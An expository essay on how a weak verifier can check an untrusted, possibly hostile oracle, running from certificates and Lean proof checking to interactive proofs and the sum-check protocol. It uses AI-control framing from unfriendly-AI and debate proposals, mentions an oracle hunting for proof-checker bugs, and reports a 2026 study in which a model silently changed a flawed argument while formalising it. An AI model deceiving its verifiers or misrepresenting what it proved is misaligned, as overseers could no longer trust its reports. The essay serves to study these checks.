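# Checking an untrusted oracle's answers: what a weak verifier can confirm, by complexity class

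## The oracle, the verifier and the classes of problems

Checking the answers of an untrusted oracle is a problem in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems take to solve. The oracle can compute a great deal, but its answers may be false. The verifier can compute far less and must decide which answers to believe. It cannot redo the oracle's work, so it needs a check that takes much less computation than finding the answer and that false answers cannot pass. Such checks exist for a wide range of questions. The range depends on how long a proof the oracle may supply, whether the verifier may ask random questions, and how many oracles it can consult.

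Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, imagined a bottled genie that is far more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers combined and wants to destroy human civilization. It can affect the world only by speaking through a filter, which the bottle's owner can program however he likes. Christiano asked whether the owner could get anything useful from the genie without relying on its good will. He looked first at tasks where a machine can check a proposed answer, such as finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers.

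The formal theory is twenty-five years older than the genie. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, and independently Babai (1985), in *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*, described a conversation in which a party with very little computing power gets good grounds to believe what a party with unlimited computing power claims. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wanted to measure how much a proof reveals beyond the truth of the theorem, and Babai wanted to classify some problems about groups of matrices that did not fit the existing complexity classes. Neither paper was motivated by hostile machines, but the weak party distrusted the powerful one from the start. Babai and Moran (1988) cast the weak party as King Arthur, who recognizes the supernatural intellect of his magician Merlin but does not trust him and has little patience.

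One way to check an oracle without proofs is to test a sample of its answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper on controlling confined AI systems, proposes that people ask only questions they could answer themselves given enough time, then test perhaps a thousand of the replies, picked at random after the system has committed to its answers. This gives a decent estimate of how often the system lies, but much less protection for any single answer. A system that lies on one question in ten thousand will pass a random test of a thousand answers about 90 per cent of the time, and a lie that the test misses may concern the question that matters most. Sampling also cannot help with questions that people could never answer unaided, which are presumably the reason for wanting a powerful oracle. Complexity theorists aim for a guarantee for each individual claim.

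### Two meanings of "oracle"

"Oracle" means nearly opposite things in AI safety and complexity theory. In AI safety, an oracle is a confined AI agent that has no physical manipulators, communicates with people only through text messages, and may well try to deceive them. In complexity theory, an oracle is usually a fixed function that a program can query for an answer in one step. It cannot lie, because the right answer is whatever value the function has.

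The two meanings conflict in work that applies complexity theory to AI. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) use "oracle" for human judgment, the standard that the powerful and possibly dishonest systems in their model have to meet. Babai, Fortnow and Lund instead use the word for a party holding a function that the verifier queries and whose properties the verifier has to test. From here on, "oracle" means the untrusted answering system, which we also call the "prover" when it argues for a claim. We call a function that a program can query but not inspect a "black box", whatever the original papers call it.

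### What a proof system has to guarantee

The theory deals with decision problems, which are infinite families of yes-or-no questions. One example is "Given a list of knights and a record of which pairs will sit side by side peacefully, can all of them sit peacefully at one round table?" Each particular list and record is an instance of this problem. The length of an instance, usually written *n*, is the number of symbols needed to write it down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or 10*n*³. Restricting answers to yes or no is less limiting than it may seem, because a user can often piece together a longer answer from a series of yes-or-no questions.

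The prover claims that the answer to an instance is "yes". The verifier is a polynomial-time algorithm that reads the instance, reads or questions whatever the prover supplies, may toss coins along the way, and finally accepts or rejects. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, state the two conditions as follows:

- Completeness: if the answer is "yes", there is a prover that makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
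- Soundness: if the answer is "no", every prover whatsoever makes the verifier accept with probability at most 1/3.

The definition allows for an untrusted prover by requiring soundness against every strategy, including those of a prover that knows the verifier's program and has unlimited computing power. Completeness requires only that one honest strategy works. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that the verifier need not trust the prover, or even know what it is, as long as it can trust the randomness of its own coins. This strong form of soundness is called statistical. Some later protocols have only computational soundness, which holds against cheating provers with limited computing power and is therefore a weaker guarantee for a user who does not know how powerful the oracle is.

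The definition covers only claims that the answer is "yes". If the prover fails to convince the verifier, the answer may still be "yes", because the prover may have been unable to make its case or may have chosen not to. A user who wants to rely on both answers needs a second proof system for claims that the answer is "no".

Repeating a test that has an error of 1/3 shrinks the error quickly. Arora and Barak illustrate this with a taste test. Marla claims that she can tell Coke from Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours each drink into an unmarked cup and chooses at random which goes on the left. Marla then tastes both and names them. She is right every time if her claim is true, but only with probability 1/2 if it is false, however clever she is, because nothing she can perceive depends on Arthur's choice. Arthur chooses afresh in each round, so a false claim passes *k* rounds with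 probability 1/2^*k*. That is 1 in 1,024 after 10 rounds, 1 in 1,048,576 after 20, and less than one in a thousand trillion after the 50 rounds used in the textbook.

In the taste test an honest prover never fails, so Arthur can reject at the first mistake. With the thresholds 2/3 and 1/3 an honest prover sometimes fails, so the verifier has to run the whole protocol many times and go with the majority. This is slower, but the probability of error falls quickly. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority after *k* runs is wrong with probability at most *e*^(−*k*/18), which is below one in a million after 249 runs. Any other fixed gap around 1/2 would work as well as 2/3 and 1/3.

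One in a million is the chance that a false claim gets through, not the chance that an accepted claim is false. Suppose an oracle makes a million claims, all of them false, and the verifier gives each one 20 rounds. On average about one will pass, and every claim that passes will be false. Only 20 more rounds push the error below one in a trillion, but the user has to consider the number of attempts when choosing the number of rounds. The coins also have to be the verifier's own. Babai and Moran note that this makes it hard for third parties to accept the outcome. A film of the taste test, for example, proves nothing to someone who suspects that Arthur told Marla where the cups were.

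### Six classes of problems

What a verifier can confirm depends on how hard the problem is, and complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources each problem requires. Babai gives good examples in his 1990 survey *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, which is partly a fable about Arthur and Merlin.

Arthur first wants to marry his 150 knights to the 150 ladies of the court so that each couple likes each other. Deciding whether such a matching exists is a problem in P, the class of decision problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Arthur, the verifier, can therefore work out the answer without the oracle.

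Next, Arthur wants to seat the 150 knights at the Round Table so that no knight sits beside an enemy. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, but if a seating plan exists, Merlin can write it down and Arthur can check the 150 pairs of neighbours. The problem is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates, which are proofs of polynomial length that a verifier can check in polynomial time.

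Now suppose that there is no such plan. "Is it impossible to seat these knights in peace?" is a problem in coNP, where the "no" answers have certificates (here, a plan that works). There are about 2 × 10^260 ways to seat 150 people round a table, too many for Arthur to check what is wrong with each. In the marriage problem, whenever a matching is impossible, some group of *k* knights like at most *k* − 1 ladies between them, and Merlin can point to that group as proof. Nobody has found an obstacle of this kind that works for every impossible seating, so in the fable Merlin goes to prison because he cannot prove his correct answer.

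PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns filling cells until one connects two opposite sides. The problem is to decide, given a position on an *n* × *n* board, whether the player to move can force a win. The game ends within *n*² moves, so a program can try every line of play one at a time, storing only the current one. A winning strategy has to include a reply to everything the opponent might do, and can be exponentially long when written out in full, so it is not an obvious certificate.

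EXP is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. One example is deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position in chess on an *n* × *n* board, with no limit on the number of moves. A game can then last exponentially many moves, but a program can solve the problem in exponential time by listing all the positions and working backwards from the checkmates.

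NEXP is to EXP as NP is to P. Its "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs that can be checked in exponential time. An example is the seating problem with 2^*n* numbered knights, where the record of friendships is replaced by a short program that takes two knights' numbers and outputs whether they will sit together in peace. The problem still fits on a page, but for *n* = 300 the seating plan contains about 2 × 10^90 names, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

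### What is proved about the classes and what is believed

The classes form a chain, in which each class contains the one before it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP

P lies within NP because a verifier can solve a problem in P without a certificate. NP lies within PSPACE because a program can try every possible certificate in turn, reusing the same memory each time. PSPACE lies within EXP because a program with *s* bits of memory can pass through only about 2^*s* different states before it repeats itself, so if it halts, it does so within exponential time. EXP lies within NEXP because a verifier with enough time to solve an EXP problem can ignore the proof. The class coNP also lies between P and PSPACE, by the same arguments with "yes" and "no" exchanged.

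Much less has been proved about which of these classes differ. The time hierarchy theorem, from the 1960s, shows that algorithms given sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems. It follows that P is smaller than EXP, and a version of the theorem for certificates shows that NP is smaller than NEXP. At least one of the steps from P to EXP must therefore be strict, but nobody has proved which. Babai and Moran remarked in 1988 that no one knew how to separate P even from PSPACE, and this is still true. Most complexity theorists believe that all five classes in the chain are different. They also believe that NP differs from coNP, which would mean that some impossible seatings have no short proof of impossibility.

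A weak user provably needs an oracle to decide who wins at chess on an *n* × *n* board, because no polynomial-time algorithm can do it. For Hex and the Round Table, the user's need for help is only a well-supported conjecture.

### How weak a "weak" verifier is

A weak verifier, in this theory, is one that runs in time polynomial in the length of the question. This limit is sensible because, at a billion steps a second, an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps handles an input of length 100 in a thousandth of a second, while one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 40 trillion years. But a polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. The same *n*³ algorithm needs more than thirty years for an input of a million symbols, though it still counts as efficient. The classes also describe only how the required resources grow as inputs get longer. A hardness theorem about *n* × *n* chess therefore doesn't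 apply to the ordinary 8 × 8 board, where the number of positions is fixed.

A polynomial-time check is most likely to be impractical when its steps require human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a language model that drafts laws or contracts, where a misplaced comma has been known to cost millions. An expert can check a draft by reading it, in time that grows only linearly with its length. Yet they consider it far too expensive to have experts read a whole contract to produce one training example. They want a verifier that consults human judgment a fixed number of times, however long the document is.

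A verifier that uses no randomness and reads a written proof of polynomial length can confirm the "yes" answers to NP problems and no others. If it can put random questions to a single oracle, it can confirm the true answer to any problem in PSPACE, but no others (IP = PSPACE). If it can question two oracles that cannot communicate with each other, or read an exponentially long proof at a few random points, it can confirm the "yes" answers to every problem in NEXP (MIP = NEXP), as Babai and colleagues proved. When the claim depends on a black box such as human judgment, IP = PSPACE no longer holds in general. Under suitable assumptions, however, two oracles that argue against each other can still let the verifier reach the right verdict with only a few queries to the black box.

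## Short written proofs that the verifier reads in full

The simplest proof an oracle can give is a certificate, such as the seating plan that Merlin writes out for Arthur. The user first chooses a checking program and a length limit, say *n*² symbols for a question of *n* symbols. The oracle then reads the question and sends a string. The verifier ignores anything past the limit, runs the program on the question and the string without using randomness, and accepts if the program outputs "yes".

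The checking program must accept at least one string within the limit if the claim is true, and none if the claim is false. The probability of accepting a false claim is therefore zero, however intelligent the oracle is and however many strings it can search.

### Two claims about 8,051

Suppose the oracle claims that 8,051 has a factor from 2 to 89, and sends 83. The verifier confirms that 83 is in that range, divides 8,051 by it, and gets exactly 97. If 8,051 had no factor in that range, any number the oracle sent would either lie outside the range or leave a remainder.

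The claim that 8,051 has no factor below 80 other than 1 needs a longer certificate, because showing one large factor does not rule out small ones. The oracle can send the full factorisation, 83 × 97, with a proof that both numbers are prime. A whole number breaks into primes in only one way, so the only factors of 8,051 above 1 are 83, 97 and 8,051. The verifier must check the primality proofs, because otherwise the oracle could hide a small factor inside a number that it falsely calls prime, such as 91, which is 7 × 13.

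Pratt's *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* (1975) showed how to write short proofs that a number is prime. To prove that 83 is prime, the oracle sends the number 2 and the factorisation 82 = 2 × 41. The verifier divides three powers of 2 by 83 and finds that 2^82 leaves remainder 1, 2^41 leaves 82 and 2^2 leaves 4. The smallest power of 2 that leaves remainder 1 must have an exponent that divides 82, and the last two results rule out 1, 2 and 41. So the powers from 2^1 to 2^82 leave 82 different remainders, none of which shares a factor above 1 with 83. These remainders must be all the numbers from 1 to 82, so 83 is prime.

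This argument assumes that 41 is prime, so the oracle has to prove that too, using the number 6 and the factorisation 40 = 2^3 × 5. For 97 it sends 5 and 96 = 2^5 × 3. It then proves in the same way that the factors in these factorisations are prime, until only tiny primes are left. The numbers shrink by at least half at each stage, and the length of the whole certificate grows only as the square of the number of digits. *PRIMES is in P* (Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, 2004) later gave a polynomial-time test for primality, so a verifier today needs only the two factors and can check the rest itself.

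Trying every possible factor of 8,051 takes a few minutes by hand, so nobody needs an oracle for it. No known algorithm factors large numbers in polynomial time on an ordinary computer, but a laptop can quickly check either kind of certificate, even for a 600-digit number. The problem "Does this number have a factor below *k*?" is therefore in both NP and coNP. This is the best case for someone with an untrusted oracle, because the oracle can prove whichever answer is true.

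### Claims with no known short proof

Most hard problems in NP seem to lack short proofs for their "no" answers. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. A formula joins variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. If so, that choice is a certificate with one bit per variable. Any problem in NP can be translated into SAT in polynomial time, so a general method for proving formulas unsatisfiable would also prove the "no" answers to the Round Table problem and every other problem in NP.

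The obvious proof that a formula is unsatisfiable is a table of every possible choice. With 100 variables the table has about 10^30 rows. Sometimes a proof can be much shorter. Take the formula

(*x* or *y*) and (*x* or not *y*) and (not *x* or *y*) and (not *x* or not *y*).

The first two brackets together imply *x*, because *y* cannot be both true and false. The last two imply "not *x*" in the same way, which contradicts the first result. Combining two brackets to eliminate a variable is called resolution, and a verifier can check each step quickly.

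Resolution does not always give short proofs. Haken (1985), in *The Intractability of Resolution*, studied formulas stating that *n* + 1 pigeons fit into *n* holes with no two sharing, which a person can immediately see is impossible by counting. The formula for *n* holes has length roughly *n*³, but Haken proved that the number of steps in any resolution proof of its unsatisfiability grows exponentially with *n*. Proof systems that can express counting arguments have polynomial-length proofs for these formulas, so Haken's theorem shows a weakness of resolution and leaves open whether some better system always gives short proofs.

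Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, defined a proof system, in effect, as any polynomial-time checker that accepts at least one proof for each unsatisfiable formula and none for a satisfiable one. They showed that a system with polynomial-length proofs for every unsatisfiable formula exists if and only if NP = coNP. If such a system exists, its proofs are certificates of unsatisfiability. Every problem in coNP translates into unsatisfiability, so every coNP problem would have certificates for its "yes" answers, and the two classes would be equal. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then unsatisfiability has certificates by definition, and the program that checks them is the required proof system.

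If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, then in every possible proof system, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of unsatisfiability. A proof that the two classes differ may be far away, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP. This follows because swapping the "yes" and "no" answers to a problem in P gives another problem in P.

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) give an example of this asymmetry in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. They asked whether the numbers from 1 to *N* can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for *N* = 7,824, and a valid colouring fits into less than a kilobyte. It becomes impossible at *N* = 7,825, and their computer-generated proof of this took up about 200 terabytes, roughly two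 hundred billion times as much. Nobody has shown that a much shorter proof is impossible, but a user would need powerful hardware just to read this one. Checking random parts of it would not help, because a single bad step could invalidate the whole proof.

### Formal proofs as certificates

Deciding whether a mathematical statement has a formal proof of at most *n* symbols is a problem in NP if the verifier may take time polynomial in *n*, and the proof is the certificate. Aaronson (2018), in *The NP genie*, imagined a looser version, in which a genie can answer only by pointing to evidence that would convince every competent person, such as the location of a missing aircraft or a sketch of how to settle P versus NP. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz objected in the comments that people are poor verifiers, since a plan for stopping climate change could convince them and still fail. Aaronson pointed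 out that mathematics at least has a mechanical check, once someone has expanded the sketch into a full proof.

A counterexample to a mathematical conjecture is a useful certificate only if the verifier can check it quickly. Aaronson noted that a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis would be a proper NP certificate, but a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture might take far too long to verify. The Collatz conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. If a counterexample's sequence kept growing, computing more terms would never confirm that it doesn't come back down.

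A proof assistant does the mechanical check, and the most prominent one in 2026 is Lean. A person or an AI system writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean's language. Lean expands the proof into a fully explicit form, and a small program called the kernel checks it. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, much as "whole number" is a type in ordinary programming, and a proof is an expression of that type. The kernel works out the expression's type, rule by rule, and compares it with the statement. Whatever helped to write the proof can be faulty or hostile, because a proof counts only if the kernel accepts it.

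The first proposal in *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, an essay on getting useful work out of a hostile AI, relies on checking written proofs. The AI's output goes only to a theorem checker, which reports whether it has received a correct proof and then discards the proof. This prevents the AI from influencing anyone through its choice among valid proofs.

The user still has to trust the kernel. An honest mathematician is unlikely to hit a bug that lets a false proof through, but an oracle trying to get its claims accepted has good reason to look for one. Checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel makes it much harder to get a false proof through, because both kernels would have to accept it. The user also has to accept the axioms. Lean proofs normally rest on three standard ones, and Lean can list every axiom a given proof uses, which matters because an oracle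 that adds a contradictory axiom can prove anything. The list also shows any use of "sorry", Lean's keyword for a missing step.

The hardest thing to check is whether the formal statement means what the user thinks it means. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) explains, and a person has to confirm that this is the real problem. Small details can matter. For example, in Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing a number by zero gives zero. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is true but worthless. The user therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it still takes an expert.

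### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, some with Lean proofs. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). For the other results, readers have only ordinary mathematical prose to check.

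The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The share withdrawn, 0.4 per cent, is a poor guide to the true error rate because readers had had only a day to check the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the results without a Lean proof, which are the majority, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

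The number of attempts also matters much more for the unchecked results. If a model produces thousands of arguments and its owner publishes those that look convincing, some of them may be wrong. A formal proof that passes the check is valid no matter how many attempts failed. OpenAI's earlier release of 1 August was small enough to avoid this problem. It contained ten results, each with a formal proof, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) described, and OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness.

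Lean can accept a formal proof even when the written proof that comes with it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors without saying so and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

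Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI announced the proof in September as the solution to a famous prize problem. One estimate in the written version controls a function's derivatives up to order *m* using another function's derivatives up to order *m* + 4. The corresponding Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order *m* + 5, so it proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

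Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the prose and check the formal statement, but someone who wants to learn the method or use an intermediate result needs the prose to be right as well. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical prose in general, because resolving its ambiguities is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. Even if they are right, an expert can still compare a particular statement with its translation.

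On 26 October OpenAI also claimed to have an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the version of SAT in which each bracket contains at most three variables. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but that bound would still refute the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. If the result holds, a record of the algorithm's run would prove that a 3-SAT formula is unsatisfiable, and for large formulas it would be far shorter than a table of every choice. It would still be longer than polynomial, so NP versus coNP would remain open. Two of the hypothesis's originators, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, agreed to examine the work with Ryan Williams of MIT. They warned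 that their involvement was not a certification, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported.

OpenAI said it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Proving this is part of another prize problem. After the Lean code came out, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, argued that the code proves only a weak form of existence that the official problem description explicitly excludes. This is one critic's view, and the physicists handling the release published their own assessment. If the critic is right, that part of the prize problem is still unsolved, even if every line of the code is valid.

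The Riemann hypothesis may be the next test. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a Lean proof he had produced with the company's model Claude, and admitted that he did not yet fully understand it. James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99 per cent certain it was correct. When Hindustan Times reported on the proof some days later, nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement was the real Riemann hypothesis.

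### Conversation without randomness

If the verifier uses no randomness, it can confirm exactly the same claims by questioning the oracle as by reading certificates. Questioning might seem more powerful, because a dishonest oracle would presumably find it harder to answer questions than to prepare a document at leisure.

Suppose a problem has a proof system in which the verifier asks questions but tosses no coins. Its first question depends only on the instance, and each later question depends only on the instance and the answers so far. An oracle that has the verifier's program can therefore compute the first question, choose an answer, compute the second question, and continue to the end. It then sends the whole transcript as a single message. The verifier reruns its program to confirm that it would have asked these questions and accepted at the end.

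If the verifier tosses no coins, a transcript of its conversation with the oracle can serve as a written proof. When the claim is true, the honest oracle's conversation ends in acceptance, so some transcript passes. When the claim is false, no transcript passes. If one did, a lying oracle could read out its answers and convince the verifier every time, but soundness allows a false claim to be accepted with probability at most 1/3. The transcript has polynomial length because the verifier runs in polynomial time. It is therefore a certificate, and the problem is in NP. Conversely, any certificate is a conversation with one message, so every problem in NP can be checked this way.

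Keeping the questions secret does not help if they are fixed in advance, because some possible prover happens to have the right answers ready.

The argument fails once the verifier tosses coins. In the taste test, Marla could write a perfect 50-round transcript even if she couldn't tell Coke from Pepsi, because she herself would decide which cup held which drink.

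## Random questions in conversation: polynomial space

A version of the taste test can settle a question that has no known certificate. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points with two lines at each, but they are not isomorphic, because the hexagon is in one piece. If two graphs are isomorphic, an oracle can prove it by writing down the renaming. If they are not, the verifier would have to rule out every possible renaming, and there are about 6 × 10^262 of these for two graphs with 150 points each.

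In 1986 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson published a way to prove by conversation that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, renames its points at random and sends the result to the prover, who must say which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can always tell, because the shuffled graph matches only one of them. If they are isomorphic, both graphs produce the same shuffled copies equally often, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. The verifier can send 20 shuffled graphs at once, and a lying prover will identify them all with probability about one in a million. Goldreich (2003) noted that this problem is not known to be in NP, so conversation with randomness may confirm claims that no certificate can.

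This test depends on hiding the coin from the prover. Goldwasser and Sipser later proved a result that Babai called surprising: any problem with an interactive proof also has one that needs no secrecy, in which the verifier sends only its coin tosses and the number of messages is about the same. The graph protocol changes a great deal in the conversion, because a prover who could see the coin would pass every round.

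### Turning a formula into a polynomial

Shuffling works because of a special property of graphs, and nobody has found a similar trick for unsatisfiable formulas or impossible seating plans. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) introduced a method that covers these too, by turning the claim into algebra. Its protocol is about matrices, but Babai and Fortnow, and also Shamir, soon adapted it to formulas, and the formula version is easier to follow.

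Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*, "not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*, and "*a* or *b*" becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*. The formula

(*x*₁ or *x*₂) and (not *x*₂ or *x*₃)

turns into the polynomial

*F* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂)(1 − *x*₂ + *x*₂*x*₃).

When every variable is 0 or 1, *F* is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false, so adding up *F* over all eight choices counts the ones that satisfy the formula. Four choices do. Two have *x*₁ true and *x*₂ false, and two have *x*₂ and *x*₃ both true, since the remaining variable can take either value.

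A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when this sum is 0. With 100 variables, the sum has far too many terms for the verifier to add up, but an interactive proof for sums would also prove formulas unsatisfiable.

A polynomial also has values at inputs such as *x*₁ = 10, which mean nothing in logic. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few inputs, so a prover who lies about the sum has to send a polynomial that is wrong almost everywhere. Checking it at one random input will probably expose the lie. An ordinary written proof may have just one wrong step, which a random check could miss.

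The verifier does all its arithmetic modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. Modulo 101, for example, 102 counts as 1 and −28 counts as 73. This keeps the numbers short and gives the verifier a finite set to draw from at random. The modulus has to be prime to guarantee that a nonzero polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros. Modulo 8, *X*² − 1 has degree 2 but is zero at 1, 3, 5 and 7. The prime also has to be larger than any possible count, because otherwise two different counts could look the same, as 1 and 4 do modulo 3.

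### The sum-check protocol

Suppose the prover claims, correctly, that the sum is 4. The sum-check protocol tests this claim by dealing with one variable in each round.

**Round 1.** The prover replaces *x*₁ with an unknown *X* and adds up *F* over the four choices of *x*₂ and *x*₃. When *x*₂ = 0, *F* equals *X* for both values of *x*₃, which gives 2*X*. When *x*₂ = 1, *F* equals *x*₃, which gives 0 + 1. The prover sends the total, 2*X* + 1. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 3, add up to the claimed sum of 4. Many other polynomials would pass this check, so the verifier draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and sends it to the prover. Since 2 × 10 + 1 = 21, the prover now has to show that *F* adds up to 21 over the four choices of *x*₂ and *x*₃ when *x*₁ = 10.

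In **round 2**, the prover replaces *x*₂ with *X* and sums *F* over the two values of *x*₃. The first bracket is 10 − 9*X*, and the second sums to 2 − *X*. Their product is 9*X*² − 28*X* + 20, which is 9*X*² + 73*X* + 20 modulo 101. Its values at 0 and 1 are 20 and 1, which sum to 21 as they should. The verifier draws 3, where the polynomial equals 17.

**Round 3.** With *x*₁ = 10 and *x*₂ = 3, the first bracket of *F* is −17 and the second is 3*X* − 2. The prover sends their product modulo 101, which is 50*X* + 34. Its values at 0 and 1 are 34 and 84, which add up to 118, or 17 modulo 101. The verifier draws 7, where the polynomial equals 81.

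No variables are left, so the verifier computes *F*(10, 3, 7) itself. It gets −17 × 19 = −323, which is 81 modulo 101, and accepts.

The verifier has read three short polynomials and evaluated *F* once, without adding up the eight terms. With 100 variables, it would need 100 rounds but still only one evaluation of *F*. The honest prover computes the enormous sums. The last step requires a formula that the verifier can evaluate at inputs like 10 and 3, so the method fails in general for claims that depend on a black box.

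### Catching a false count

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 5. The true polynomial, 2*X* + 1, would fail the first check because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. The prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 3*X* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 4. The two polynomials agree only at 0. If the verifier draws 0, the prover's next claim is true, and the prover can win by answering honestly from then on. After any other draw, the prover has to defend another false claim.

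The table shows what happens if the verifier makes the same draws as before and the prover always picks a polynomial that passes the check and agrees with the true polynomial at as many values as possible.

| Round | True polynomial | Prover's polynomial | They agree at | Draw | True value | Prover's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*X* + 1 | 3*X* + 1 | 0 | 10 | 21 | 31 |
| 2 | 9*X*² + 73*X* + 20 | 10*X*² + 62*X* + 30 | 1 and 10 | 3 | 17 | 3 |
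| 3 | 50*X* + 34 | 36*X* + 34 | 0 | 7 | 81 | 84 |

The prover passes the check in every round. But at the end the verifier calculates that *F*(10, 3, 7) is 81, while the prover's last polynomial gives 84, so the verifier rejects the claim.

Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* values, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most *d* and so has at most *d* zeros. A prover that sends a false polynomial therefore escapes detection by a random draw with probability at most *d*/101. The degrees in the three rounds are 1, 2 and 1, because *x*₂ appears in both brackets and the other variables each appear in only one. The total probability of accepting a false count is at most (1 + 2 + 1)/101, or about 4 per cent.

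The verifier must also reject any polynomial whose degree is too high. Otherwise the prover could send one of degree 100 that agrees with the true polynomial at 100 of the 101 values the verifier could draw.

A larger prime reduces the error and adds very little work. With the 19-digit prime 2^61 − 1 in place of 101, the same three rounds have an error below 2 in 10^18. Matching that modulo 101 would take thirteen runs. For *n* variables of degree at most *d* and a prime *p*, *Lecture Notes 22*, from a course that uses Arora and Barak's textbook, gives the bound *dn*/*p*, with *p* between 2^*n* and 2^(*n*+1). For a formula with 100 variables and 300 brackets of three variables each, the degrees add up to at most 900, so the error is at most 900/2^100, which is less than one in 10^27. In the protocol of Lund and colleagues, the prover supplies the prime with a short proof that it is prime,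 so the verifier doesn't have to find it.

The prover may see each random number only after it has sent the polynomial for that round. If it knew that the first number would be 10, it could send a false polynomial that passes the check and has the correct value at 10, then answer honestly for the rest of the conversation. The protocol therefore gives no protection against a prover that can predict the verifier's random number generator, however large the prime is.

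### Merlin's release from prison

In Babai's fable, Merlin is still in prison when the new protocol reaches him by e-mail on 13 December 1989, the day Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan actually announced it. Merlin converts the seating problem into a matrix with 103,680,300 rows. He offers to convince Arthur, with a 1 in 2^1000 chance of error, that the matrix's permanent is zero, which means that no peaceful seating exists.

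The permanent is a sum of products like the determinant, but without the minus signs. If the rows of a matrix are knights, the columns are ladies and a 1 marks each pair who like each other, the permanent counts the ways to marry everyone to someone they like. Finding one matching is easy, but counting them all is at least as hard as any problem in NP. To prove the value of the permanent of an *N* × *N* matrix, the prover states the permanents of *N* smaller matrices, each with one row and one column missing, and the verifier checks that they combine to give the claimed total. If the original claim was false, at least one of the new ones is also false, but the verifier does not know which.

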